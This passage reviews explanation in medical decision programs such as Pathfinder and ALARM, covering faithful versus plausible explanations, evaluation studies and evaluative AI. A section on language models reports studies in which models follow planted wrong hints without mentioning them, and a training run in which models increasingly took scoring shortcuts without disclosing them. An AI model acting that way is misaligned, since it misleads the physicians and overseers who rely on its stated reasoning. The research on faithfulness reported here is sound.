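Another way to spare physicians the arithmetic is to leave the numbers out. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, describe a program that does this for decision trees, diagrams that set out the possible actions, their outcomes, and the probability and utility of each outcome. The program explains why one branch has a higher expected utility than another in three steps:

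1. It compares the branches to find what is responsible for the difference. This may be an outcome that only one branch has, or a probability or utility that differs between corresponding parts of the two branches.
2. It picks the most significant of these differences, chooses a technique for explaining them, and builds a symbolic expression that justifies the decision.
3. It translates the expression into English, with no formulas, probabilities or utilities.

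Henrion and colleagues describe QXQ, an earlier system by the same three researchers that also compared the most important outcomes of each decision in qualitative terms. Unlike a row of bars, a text like this can give a physician a medical reason, such as the danger of leaving a disease untreated. Langlotz and colleagues suggest that combining decision analysis with this kind of symbolic reasoning may produce explanations that clinicians find more persuasive and acceptable than those from either method alone.

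But a persuasive text explanation can mislead if it hides how close the decision is. Suppose a patient may have a serious disease, and the utilities are 0.9 for treating it, 0.2 for leaving it untreated, 0.95 for treating a patient who doesn't have it, and 1 for leaving a healthy patient alone. If the probability of disease is 0.7, treatment has an expected utility of 0.915 and waiting has 0.44. If the probability is 0.07, the figures are 0.947 and 0.944. Treatment is the better choice in both cases, and a program could justify it in both by explaining that missing the disease is much worse than treating a healthy patient. In the second case, though, a patient who minded unnecessary treatment slightly more, and gave it a utility of 0.94, would do better to wait. A physician who saw the expected utilities would know to ask how the patient felt about unnecessary treatment.

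A summary of the most significant differences is also easiest to write when there are few of them, as is often the case when choosing between two treatments. Pathfinder's questions involved many differences when the program compared dozens of individual diseases. Grouping the diseases first leaves fewer differences to describe in words or show in a bar graph.

Some programs kept the probabilities but translated them into phrases. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) reports that people understand such phrases better than numbers, and describes a scale that Elsaesser devised in 1990. The scale uses "almost certain" for probabilities from 0.91 to 0.99 and "improbable" for those from 0.09 to 0.18. It describes changes using the ratio of the new probability to the old. A disease is "a great deal more likely" if its probability has risen by a factor of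 at least 5, and "much more likely" if the factor is between 2.5 and 5.

A scale based on probability ratios can give its strongest phrase to the weaker of two pieces of evidence. If the probability of metastatic carcinoma rises from 0.004 to 0.02, the disease is described as "a great deal more likely", although the evidence weighs only about 2.3 bits and the disease remains very improbable. Evidence that raises another disease from 0.5 to 0.9 weighs 3.17 bits, but the ratio is only 1.8, too low even for "much more likely". Elsaesser and Henrion later found that the phrases people choose depend more on the difference between the old and new probabilities than on their ratio or odds ratio.

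That result may be a reason for caution about bar graphs too, because an evidence weight is the logarithm of a ratio of odds. A bar of 3.17 bits can represent a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 or from 0.001 to 0.009, and a pathologist would probably consider only the first change large. Phrases don't remove the ambiguity, because people interpret them differently in different contexts, as Henrion and colleagues note. Displaying the probabilities before and after each possible answer next to the bars would show both how strong the evidence is and how much difference it makes for the particular patient.

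## Whether the explanation describes the actual reasoning

An explanation can be clear and medically correct without giving the program's reason for asking a question. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* applies two terms from Jacovi and Goldberg to biomedical decisions. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the program reached its decision, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. An explanation can be one without being the other. A full list of the contributions to one of Pathfinder's scores would be faithful but useless to a pathologist. A well-written textbook paragraph might convince the pathologist even if the program never used it.

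### Changing the reasoning or adding an account

The Pathfinder team simplified the program's reasoning enough to explain it. The program compared a few groups of diseases, chose the feature that best separated them, and drew its bar graph from the same group probabilities. Horvitz treated people's limited attention as a constraint on the calculation, like a limit on computing time. On this view, a slightly less informative question that the pathologist understands can be more useful than the most informative one.

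In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) left the system's reasoning unchanged and used a largely separate process to build an explanation afterwards. They had presented the idea in a 1989 conference paper, *Reconstructive Explanation*. They argued that most explanation facilities displayed little more than a trace of the program's steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it. In their view, an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add further knowledge to support the result, so they treated explaining as a complex problem of its own.

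Applied to lymph nodes, their method would let the program still compare all 60 diseases. After it recommended a feature, a second program would use the recommendation and the current differential to search a store of medical knowledge for a reason that a pathologist would accept. XPLAIN also drew on medical knowledge that the advisory program didn't contain, but XPLAIN had used that knowledge to write the program, so its explanations gave the actual reasons for what the program did.

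Pathfinder did not always follow its own design. When it chose a question by comparing every disease and then graphed only the two leading ones, the graph was a simplified account added afterwards. The graph reflected how Pathfinder chose the question only when it compared groups of diseases and graphed those same groups.

### What each design protects

Faithfulness matters most when the program is wrong. In the invented example with two benign and two malignant diseases, feature Y is present in 90 percent of malignant cases and 10 percent of benign ones. If someone swapped these two numbers when entering them, Y's information gain would still be 0.531 bits, because the gain measures how well a feature separates the groups, regardless of which group has the feature more often. The program would still recommend Y, and the recommendation would look sensible.

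The bar for "present" points towards benign disease in a graph drawn from the faulty numbers, and a pathologist who knows that Y is a sign of cancer will notice the error. A separate account written from a textbook would correctly describe Y as a sign of cancer, so the pathologist would report that Y was present without being alerted to the error, and the program would lower the probability of malignancy from 0.5 to 0.1. The second program might still expose the mistake later if it found no medical support for the final diagnosis, but by then the pathologist would have been working from a bad differential diagnosis for some time.

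The best argument for a separate account is that the program doesn't have to reason any worse to be understood. When Ben-Bassat and Teeni made a program copy human shortcuts, three of their four strategies performed significantly worse than considering every possibility. A program with a separate explanation can use whatever method gives the best advice, even one too complicated for anyone to follow.

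A program can also give different explanations to different people. A specialist may want to know which two lymphomas a feature separates, while a general pathologist may first need to know why the feature occurs in either of them. Pathfinder's probabilities recorded how often a feature occurs in a disease but not the biological reason, so even an explanation that matched its reasoning exactly could not have included that reason.

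People also accept reconstructed explanations from human experts. Physicians often couldn't justify their own rules to Clancey's group, so one who does give a tidy justification may be working it out on the spot. Such a justification can still help a colleague judge the advice by giving them an independent argument for the conclusion. But it is poor evidence of how the physician reached that conclusion, or of whether the same method will work on the next patient.

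### One question under both designs

The designs differ when the displayed account omits one of the program's reasons. For example, suppose the same four diseases are equally likely, and a new feature V is always present in M1, present in 80 percent of B1 cases, and never present in B2 or M2. The pathologist can look for V or for Y.

| | V | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain for the four diseases | 0.812 bits | 0.531 bits |
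| Information gain for benign against malignant | 0.007 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Chance of naming the disease afterwards | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Chance of correctly calling it benign or malignant afterwards | 0.55 | 0.90 |

A program that compares individual diseases asks about V because V is good at separating B1 and M1 from B2 and M2, pairs that mean nothing to a pathologist. Suppose a second program explains the question using familiar categories, reporting that V is more common in malignant disease than in benign disease. This is true, since V occurs in 50 percent of malignant cases and 40 percent of benign ones. But that difference accounts for only 0.007 of the 0.812 bits of information V provides, less than 1 percent of the first program's reason for asking.

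This could easily mislead a pathologist who wants to rule out cancer. Finding V would raise the probability of malignancy only from 0.50 to 0.56. If the pathologist had known why the program preferred V, they would have looked for Y instead.

The program that compares groups asks about Y, and its graph shows the comparison that led to that choice. The choice suits a pathologist who wants to rule out cancer. A pathologist who needs to name the disease after one observation would do slightly better with V, but the graph doesn't show that V was available.

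A program could make the separate account safer by calculating how much of a feature's score the stated reason covers and warning the pathologist when the share is small. This is possible because a feature's information gain for diseases includes its gain for groups. For feature Z, which identified all four diseases in an earlier example, the reason "it separates benign from malignant" covers 1 of 2 bits, and a pathologist who acted on it would not go wrong. For V, the program would have to warn that the stated reason was almost irrelevant. With 60 diseases, there may be no better reason to give, which was the Pathfinder team's original difficulty.

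### What a faithful justification leaves out

Once the groups are fixed, a justification by groups accurately explains the program's choice of question, but it doesn't explain why the program used those groups. If the pathologist asked why the program was separating benign from malignant disease at all, the program could truthfully have answered from its own records only that the hierarchy or the user had specified it. MYCIN had a similar limitation when its clauses put meningitis before bacterial meningitis. The TUBA program could have given a better answer, because it grouped diseases by how little harm would come from failing to distinguish them.

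The justification also doesn't show which question a finer analysis would have recommended. In the example, someone would have to run the calculation again for the four individual diseases to see that V scores higher than Y. Pathfinder made this fairly easy for pathologists who thought of it, because they could compare the questions it recommended under different groupings. A program could run both analyses automatically and report when their results differ, but this would require the computation that grouping avoids, and the pathologist would again need an explanation of why V scored higher in the finer analysis.

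Switching groupings can also produce an explanation that differs from the program's actual reasoning. Pathfinder's two graphs for the medullary sinuses were both correct about the evidence, but the program had used one particular analysis to recommend that feature, so at most one graph could show the comparison behind the recommendation. A user who tries several groupings until the question looks reasonable has found a plausible explanation, but it may not describe how the program chose the question.

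An explanation can faithfully describe the simplified reasoning even if that reasoning is poor. For example, one sentence could faithfully explain a program that always asked about the alphabetically first feature. Horvitz's defence of grouping therefore also depended on his claim that it made the questions only slightly worse, and a faithful graph is no evidence for that claim.

### When a language model writes out its reasoning

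It is harder to check whether an explanation describes the actual reasoning with language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that write their answers a piece at a time. Anyone who read Pathfinder's formulas could work out whether a graph showed the comparison that had selected a question. A language model's answer comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody specified how they should produce it. Many language models write out reasoning steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps can affect the answer, because everything the model has written so far is part of the input for what it writes next. But the model can also arrive at the answer directly from the question, without relying on the steps.

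Researchers test this by changing something and checking whether the answer and the written reasoning change with it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. They then asked the questions again with a line added to the end, such as a hint that the correct answer was option B. When the hint was wrong, the models usually followed it:

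| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | almost never |

In nearly all these cases the model had given a different answer without the hint, so the hint caused the change. A physician reading the explanations from ChatGPT or Gemini would have found medical arguments for the wrong option and no mention of the hint. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint more often, but Claude followed it about as often as the other models did. Afolabi and colleagues detected mentions by searching for set patterns of words, so they may have missed some subtle ones.

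Their other main experiment is less convincing. Each model had to support every reasoning step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, and the answer changed for only about 10 percent of the steps. They conclude that the answer didn't depend on most of the steps. But a case description often contains several findings that point to the same disease, and a careful physician would also keep the diagnosis if one of them were missing. The researchers also found that blanking a quotation corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. However, the models had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly, and the difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT.

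In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. Some of their edits changed a clinical detail, for example by reversing a symptom's severity, turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or changing the patient's age or sex. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer.

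Xu and colleagues could examine the written reasoning of 11 of the models, all of which anyone can download. In 72.9 percent of these edits, the reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. The unchanged answer alone would prove little, because two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. The omission is stronger evidence, since a physician who reads "does not report fever" would be expected to consider it even if the diagnosis stayed the same. A model might have considered the detail without writing about it, so they also cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, or replaced an important word, and had the model continue from there. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Telling nine of the models to answer without written reasoning also made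 little difference to the typical model's accuracy.

They call such reasoning "decorative" because it doesn't drive the answer, and they distinguish it from reasoning that misdescribes what does. Like a reconstructed explanation, decorative reasoning can still help a physician by setting out an argument to check, but it can't show that the model took account of the patient's details. The 11 downloadable models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, so the 72.9 percent figure doesn't measure the best current systems or free-text diagnosis.

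*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that tests with hints are too harsh because written reasoning has to compress a very large computation into a short text, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the models could use more computation, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90 percent in some settings. The paper also reports that a hint could change the written reasoning, and through it the answer, without being mentioned.

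This is a fair objection to using the hint test as the only measure, but it is less help to a physician, for whom an omission matters if knowing the missing fact would change what they did. The account of V was true but incomplete, and it still sent the pathologist to the wrong feature. By the same standard, leaving out a hint that turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one is a serious omission. A model's omissions may also not be random. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini treated misleading hints very differently in the medical study, so a result for one model and task is a poor guide to another.

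Training models to write better reasoning, an obvious remedy, can change the text without changing the behaviour. Google described such a case when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, in Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and in the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model, looking for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

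Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements showing that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in a model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the model to mention shortcuts less often. Pathfinder's builders had simplified the calculation, which made the explanation simpler. By contrast, rewarding a medical model for reasoning that physicians like to read would optimize only the text, and could produce explanations that are more plausible but less faithful.

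## What the tests and the use of these systems showed

The Pathfinder team put most of their testing effort into the accuracy of the program's advice. Whether users understood its explanations and whether those explanations led to better decisions are different questions, and each needs separate evidence. Users may not understand an accurate program's explanations, and a clear explanation may persuade a physician to accept a wrong diagnosis.

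### How closely the program matched its expert

The earliest evidence was Nathwani's reaction to the unannounced switch from the Dempster–Shafer theory to Bayes's theorem. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* reports that after several cases with the new method, he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" He had no reason to expect an improvement, but this was one person's impression of a few cases. An expert's satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy, and Nathwani had been happy with the earlier version too, which he now thought was worse.

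Heckerman checked that impression with a formal study in 1988. A pathology resident examined 26 cases under the microscope and listed the features of each. Heckerman then ran the lists through three methods of calculation: Bayes's theorem with independent features, a method related to MYCIN's certainty factors, and the Dempster–Shafer method. Nathwani, who saw only the lists, wrote down his own probability for each disease. He then rated the three sets of results from 0 to 10, without knowing which method had produced which, and had a chance to revise his probabilities afterward.

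Bayes's theorem and the certainty-factor method each led to the same diagnosis as Nathwani's revised probabilities in 17 of the 24 cases that Heckerman analysed, and the Dempster–Shafer method did so in 12. Heckerman also used Nathwani's utilities to estimate the harm from the disagreements in *micromorts*, one-in-a-million chances of death. On average, the harm was about 10,000 micromorts greater with the Dempster–Shafer method than with Bayes's theorem, equivalent to an extra 1 in 100 risk of dying. The certainty-factor method did no worse than Bayes's theorem on this measure, although Nathwani rated it lower.

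Heckerman left out two of the 26 cases because Nathwani found their lists of observations confusing. In both, Bayes's theorem and the certainty-factor method had given every disease a probability of zero. Dropping them makes sense in a comparison of methods, but it makes the program look better than it was, since a pathologist with a confusing set of observations is the kind of user who needs help. On the other hand, Nathwani judged 70 percent of the cases more difficult than average, and half had an unusual number of technical faults, such as tears in the tissue.

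Heckerman did not show the resident which features Pathfinder recommended, so that the quality of its questions would not affect the comparison. The study therefore provides no evidence about those questions, whether Pathfinder chose them by disease or by group.

### What better probabilities were worth

Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared version III, which treated features as independent, with version IV, which allowed for dependencies. They used 53 consecutive cases that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani. One community pathologist examined the slides and entered the same observations into both versions. Nathwani then rated the two lists of probabilities without knowing which version had produced each.

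For each case, they also calculated an expected loss. Let $p_E$ be Nathwani's probabilities, based on the pathologist's observations, and let $d_E$ be the best diagnosis under those probabilities. If the program's probabilities make $d_P$ the best diagnosis, the loss is

$$L=\sum_j p_E(d_j)\,\big[u(d_j,d_E)-u(d_j,d_P)\big]$$

The loss is zero whenever the two diagnoses agree, even if the probabilities behind them differ. If they disagree, the loss depends on how much worse off the patient would be with the program's diagnosis, according to Nathwani's probabilities and utilities.

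| | Version III (independent features) | Version IV (dependent features) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating out of 10 (standard deviation) | 7.99 (2.32) | 8.94 (1.51) |
| Mean expected loss in micromorts (standard deviation) | 340 (1,684) | 16 (104) |
| Same best diagnosis as the expert | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |

In their 1989 update, Heckerman and colleagues call the differences in ratings and losses significant, at levels of 0.007 and 0.07 respectively. Heckerman and Nathwani later gave the level for losses as 0.08. Each level is the probability that a difference at least as large would arise by chance if the two versions were equally good. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only the difference in ratings is significant.

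Version III's average loss of 340 micromorts depends heavily on a few cases, because only six of the 53 had any loss. The total was about 18,000 micromorts, and a standard deviation of 1,684 means that at least one case had a loss of at least about 8,500. A single patient therefore accounted for nearly half or more of the total.

Heckerman and Nathwani also asked whether the improvement justified the work. Version IV had taken about 40 hours longer to build. At Nathwani's rate of $20 per micromort, the better version was worth roughly $6,000 per case to a patient with his preferences. If he and Heckerman together earned $400 an hour, the extra work would pay for itself after three cases. His answers in the 1988 study had implied only $10 per micromort. At that rate it would take five cases, which is still a good return. The calculation assumes that the pathologist never overrules the program.

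They then looked for the causes of the improvement. Nathwani rated version IV more than 1.5 points above version III in 12 cases and more than 1.5 points below it in three. Representing dependencies contributed to eight of the 12 improvements, but the pathologist had reported features that depended on each other in only three of those eight cases. In the other five, the benefit was indirect. For example, Nathwani found it easier to judge the colour of a large cell's cytoplasm once he could specify what kind of cell it was, so he supplied better probabilities.

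In two of the 12 cases, version IV's advantage came partly from what Nathwani had learned. He had originally said that certain clusters of cells never occurred in most diseases. During an earlier evaluation he saw small numbers of them where he hadn't expected any, and he watched for them in his daily work over the following year.

The study's main weakness is how much it depended on Nathwani. He supplied the probabilities and utilities, rated the results and set the standard for the correct diagnosis. The only other pathologist had recently trained under him and knew most of the program's terminology. The results show that version IV reproduced his judgement well, but they do not establish that it found the right disease.

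Heckerman and Nathwani go further and conclude that version IV was at least as accurate as the expert. They argue that its average loss of 16 micromorts was not statistically distinguishable from the expert's loss of zero, and that the design gave the program no credit for cases in which it was right and he was wrong. The second point is fair, but his loss was zero by definition, and failing to detect a difference in 53 cases doesn't establish that there is none.

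The researchers did not use the true disease as the standard because pathologists who don't specialise in lymph nodes overlook some features and misidentify others, and it seemed unfair to blame the program's calculations for bad observations. In a separate study, these errors had completely hidden the difference between the two versions when the researchers judged them against the true diagnosis. This justifies the design, but it also means that a more accurate way of combining evidence may not help patients much if the pathologist enters the wrong evidence.

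The community pathologist could look at the features that both versions recommended, but she entered the same observations into each, so the study did not compare the two versions' questions. It also did not test the problem-solving hierarchy. Heckerman says in a footnote that a program's usability and its effect on physicians' decisions are critical to its acceptance, but that he concentrated on accuracy because his new methods affected it most directly.

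### Whether users understood the questions

The evidence that grouping made Pathfinder easier to understand is the developers' observation that users found the ungrouped questions confusing. This is believable evidence of a problem, since developers have little reason to invent faults in their own program, but much weaker evidence that grouping solved it. The 1989 update describes the new facility but does not report how well users understood the questions before and after they had it.

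None of the published Pathfinder evaluations discussed here compares pathologists who used the hierarchy with pathologists who did not. Grouping changed both the question and its justification, so a pathologist might do better with the hierarchy because the program asked about a more familiar distinction, or because the bar graph made the reason for the question clear. Researchers would have to separate these effects, which they could do by keeping the probabilities the same and independently varying whether the program chose questions by disease or by group and whether it showed a graph. They could then ask pathologists to predict which hypothesis each answer would favour, and record how many observations they made and whether they reached the right diagnosis.

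Researchers did run experiments on other programs that explained probabilities. Elsaesser built a facility to explain how evidence changes a probability under Bayes's theorem. *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference* (Elsaesser, 1987) reports that people without specialist knowledge found the facility acceptable and understood the results better. This gives some support to explanations like Pathfinder's bar graph, which also shows the effect of evidence. It is less relevant to the hierarchy, which was meant to make the choice and order of questions understandable.

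### Whether explanations improved decisions

In a more demanding experiment, reported in *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference*, Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE, a program that explains the conclusions of other programs. They used it with ALARM, an anaesthesia program that calculates the probabilities of several emergencies during surgery from the patient's monitor readings. INSITE could show which findings supported a conclusion, which conflicted with it, and the chain of reasoning by which each finding affected it.

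Six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students each assessed ten written cases. For each case, they listed the problems they suspected and what they would do next, then consulted ALARM and answered again. Each person had INSITE's explanations for five cases and only ALARM's probabilities for the other five, which gave 65 assessments under each condition. An anaesthesiologist who had not worked on either program judged whether the suspected diagnoses were correct.

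| Number of assessments in which the person ... | Without explanations | With explanations | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ended with a larger share of wrong diagnoses | 6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| ended with a smaller share of wrong diagnoses | 13 | 16 | – |
| added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| chose actions that showed more confidence, in the anaesthesiologist's judgement | 19 | 31 | below 0.05 |
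| thought ALARM's model failed to capture the essence of the case | 14 | 24 | 0.10 |
| rated the advice better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 | not significant |
| rated the presentation better than "clear" | 0 | 8 | 0.01 |

The explanations helped mainly by preventing new mistakes and did much less to remove mistakes people had already made. When people saw ALARM's probabilities without explanations, they sometimes added wrong diagnoses, even though ALARM had ranked the correct diagnosis first in every case. This happened only once when they also saw the explanations.

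People made fewer errors when the advice came with explanations, but they did not rate it as more helpful. A survey of users' opinions would have missed this main benefit. The 1981 survey in which physicians ranked explanation first should be read with the same caution, since what people ask for or enjoy may differ from what improves their work.

The experiment was small, and the statistics probably make its results look more certain than they were. The 65 assessments under each condition came from the same 13 people, and one person's answers to five cases are likely to resemble each other.

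A more important limitation is that Suermondt and Cooper chose only cases that ALARM diagnosed correctly, to avoid misleading the participants. An improvement therefore meant closer agreement with the program. The participants' greater confidence was justified in these cases, but it would have been dangerous if ALARM had been wrong. Their harsher opinions of ALARM's model suggest that the explanations made them more critical, though the evidence is weak, with a significance level of 0.10. The experiment could not show whether they would have rejected bad advice.

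Suppose a physician and a program disagree about 100 patients, one of them is right each time, and the physician accepts the program's diagnosis half the time when it comes without an explanation. Adding explanations could make all of the program's diagnoses more persuasive, including the wrong ones, or it could help the physician tell which ones are right.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions if the program is right about 60 patients | Correct decisions if it is right about 40 |
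|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Explanations that only persuade | 70% | 70% | 54 | 46 |
| Explanations that help the physician judge | 70% | 30% | 70 | 70 |

Explanations that only persuade are useful when the program is usually right in disagreements and harmful when it is usually wrong. If researchers test only cases in which the program is right, both kinds of explanation raise acceptance from 50 to 70 percent, and the researchers can't tell them apart.

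The same problem affects an experiment on accounting. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system that offered three types of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, a justification for its conclusions, and an account of its strategy. The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the advice, and justification changed their attitudes the most.

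That result supports Swartout's view that users need the reasons behind a program's steps, not only a list of them. It is less encouraging for a method meant mainly to make a program's strategy easier to follow, although the auditors were evaluating conclusions, while Pathfinder's users were deciding whether to answer a question. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply to other fields in which decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Medical diagnosis often fits this description. But when a decision is hard to verify, greater acceptance of a program's advice is also harder to interpret, because neither the user nor the researcher can easily tell whether the advice was sound.

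### Pathfinder in pathologists' hands

The team rewrote Pathfinder for ordinary office computers and named the commercial version Intellipath. The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling it to practising and trainee pathologists in North America in 1988. In 1992, Heckerman and colleagues called it a commercial success and reported that about 200 pathologists were using it. By then the team had also built versions for other tissues, including breast, bone, skin and stomach.

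Besides its diagnostic program, Intellipath had a library of images on videodisc, descriptions of diseases and features, references to the medical literature, and a tool that wrote reports. *Integrated Expert Systems and Videodisc in Surgical Pathology*, by Nathwani, Heckerman and colleagues, states the aim as helping pathologists learn and teach as well as diagnose. Some buyers may have wanted the images more than the advice. The number of users is evidence that pathologists would accept such a package, but it doesn't show how often they asked for a recommended feature or looked at the justification for it.

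The images could help pathologists recognise features such as monocytoid cells, which better calculations and bar graphs could not do. A pathologist who was unsure whether a feature was present could look at typical and unusual examples of it.

The project then won funding for a clinical trial. According to the description on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, the researchers planned a randomised trial with general pathologists at several centres. They wanted to measure separately how well the program helped pathologists identify features and how well it helped them combine features into a diagnosis. They also planned a study of pathologists' attitudes to such programs. The four papers listed under the grant concern the program's design and diagnostic performance.

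One of those papers, *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology* (Nathwani, 1997), reports a test of whether pathologists did better with Pathfinder than without it. Nineteen pathologists examined slides from 30 lymph nodes. Two experts had agreed on the correct diagnosis for each slide, so the standard depended less on one person than in the earlier studies. After some training, ten of the pathologists diagnosed 15 slides with Pathfinder while the other nine diagnosed the same slides without it. The groups then swapped conditions for the other 15 slides.

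| Correct diagnoses | First 15 slides | Other 15 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Group of ten | 35% with Pathfinder | 37% without |
| Group of nine | 27% without | 44% with Pathfinder |

Overall, the pathologists were right 40 percent of the time with Pathfinder and 32 percent of the time without it, a difference with a significance level of 0.02. The larger rise from 27 to 44 percent in the group of nine probably overstates the program's effect, because the other group also improved slightly when it stopped using Pathfinder. All four figures are consistent with Pathfinder adding about 7 or 8 percentage points in each round, and with scores rising another 9 or 10 points in the second round because the slides were easier or the pathologists had improved with practice.

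Another possibility is that the group of ten remembered something they had learned from Pathfinder after they stopped using it, which would also explain why their accuracy did not fall. The design can't rule this out, since everyone in that group had used the program before diagnosing slides without it. After using Pathfinder, pathologists were also less likely to report combinations of features that fit no disease, which may be a sign that they learned from it.

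This is the best evidence that Pathfinder improved decisions, but it applies to the program as a whole. The pathologists who used Pathfinder received both a ranked list of diseases and suggestions about what to look at next, so the eight-point difference doesn't measure how much the suggestions contributed, let alone the explanations for them.

The pathologists still misdiagnosed 60 percent of the slides when they used Pathfinder. Nathwani reports that the program was significantly better than they were at reaching a logical diagnosis from a given set of features. These results suggest that many of the remaining errors came from the features the pathologists reported. A clearer reason for looking at a feature might make a pathologist look more carefully, but it would not teach them what the feature looks like.

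## Hypothesis-led explanation in current diagnostic AI

Pathfinder displayed the probability of each disease and left the diagnosis to the physician. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) argues that modern decision aids should also leave the decision to their users, because people are bad at judging when to follow a program's recommendation. He calls this approach *evaluative AI*.

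### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller explains the idea with two imaginary friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always says which choice is best, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks which choices the person deciding has in mind and gives evidence for and against each, without ever recommending one.

Most explainable AI makes a recommendation and explains why it is right. A physician who suspects a different disease from the one recommended learns little except why that disease is wrong. Some users accept wrong recommendations (over-reliance), and others reject correct ones (under-reliance). Adding an explanation often fixes neither problem, partly because many people pay it little attention. With an evaluative tool, the physician proposes one or more diseases, and the program presents the evidence for and against each. Miller recommends this approach for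 medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely enough to leave time for thought.

When Miller described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But the names make it easy to guess which answer Miller hoped for, and people may enjoy Prudence less in daily work. Miller also cites experiments in which participants had to decide for themselves before seeing a recommendation. This slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked it least of the designs they tried. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running clinical case study that used evaluative AI, acknowledges that the approach takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

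Pathfinder shared some features with Prudence. It offered questions only on request, and pathologists could choose which groups of diseases to compare. But it also recommended the next observation and ranked the diseases, and a user could easily treat the top-ranked disease as a recommendation.

The resemblance is not evidence of influence. Miller cites a 1993 work on explanation by Moore and XPLAIN's builder, Swartout, but derives the design of evaluative AI from psychology and philosophy. One source is Peirce's account of how people form hypotheses to explain a surprising observation and then judge them. Another is research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that experts use intuition to reach a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. Miller therefore wants a tool to start from the physician's hunch instead of suppressing it, and cites a gastroenterology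 study in which intuition produced better diagnoses than hypothetico-deductive reasoning.

### An experiment with house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested hypothesis-led explanation using evidence weights, the measure behind the bars on Pathfinder's graph. They took the measure from recent work on explanation that builds on the statistician I. J. Good. Their graph resembles Pathfinder's, and the shared roots in older statistical work are enough to explain the similarity.

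The 302 participants were members of the public, recruited online, so the task had to be one that needs no specialist knowledge. They judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age, location and quality of construction. The researchers chose the houses so that the program was right about six and wrong about six. Each participant saw one of three displays:

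- *Recommendation*: the program's predicted price and the weight of each feature for or against it.
- *Explanation only*: the same weights without the prediction, so participants did not know which price the weights were about.
- *Hypothesis-driven*: the weights for all three prices, without a prediction.

Participants divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers scored them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). A lower score is better.

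| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the program when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better Brier score than either of the other groups and took no longer, but the improvement was small. A person who claimed 50 percent confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25, whether or not the answers were correct, and beaten the average of all three groups.

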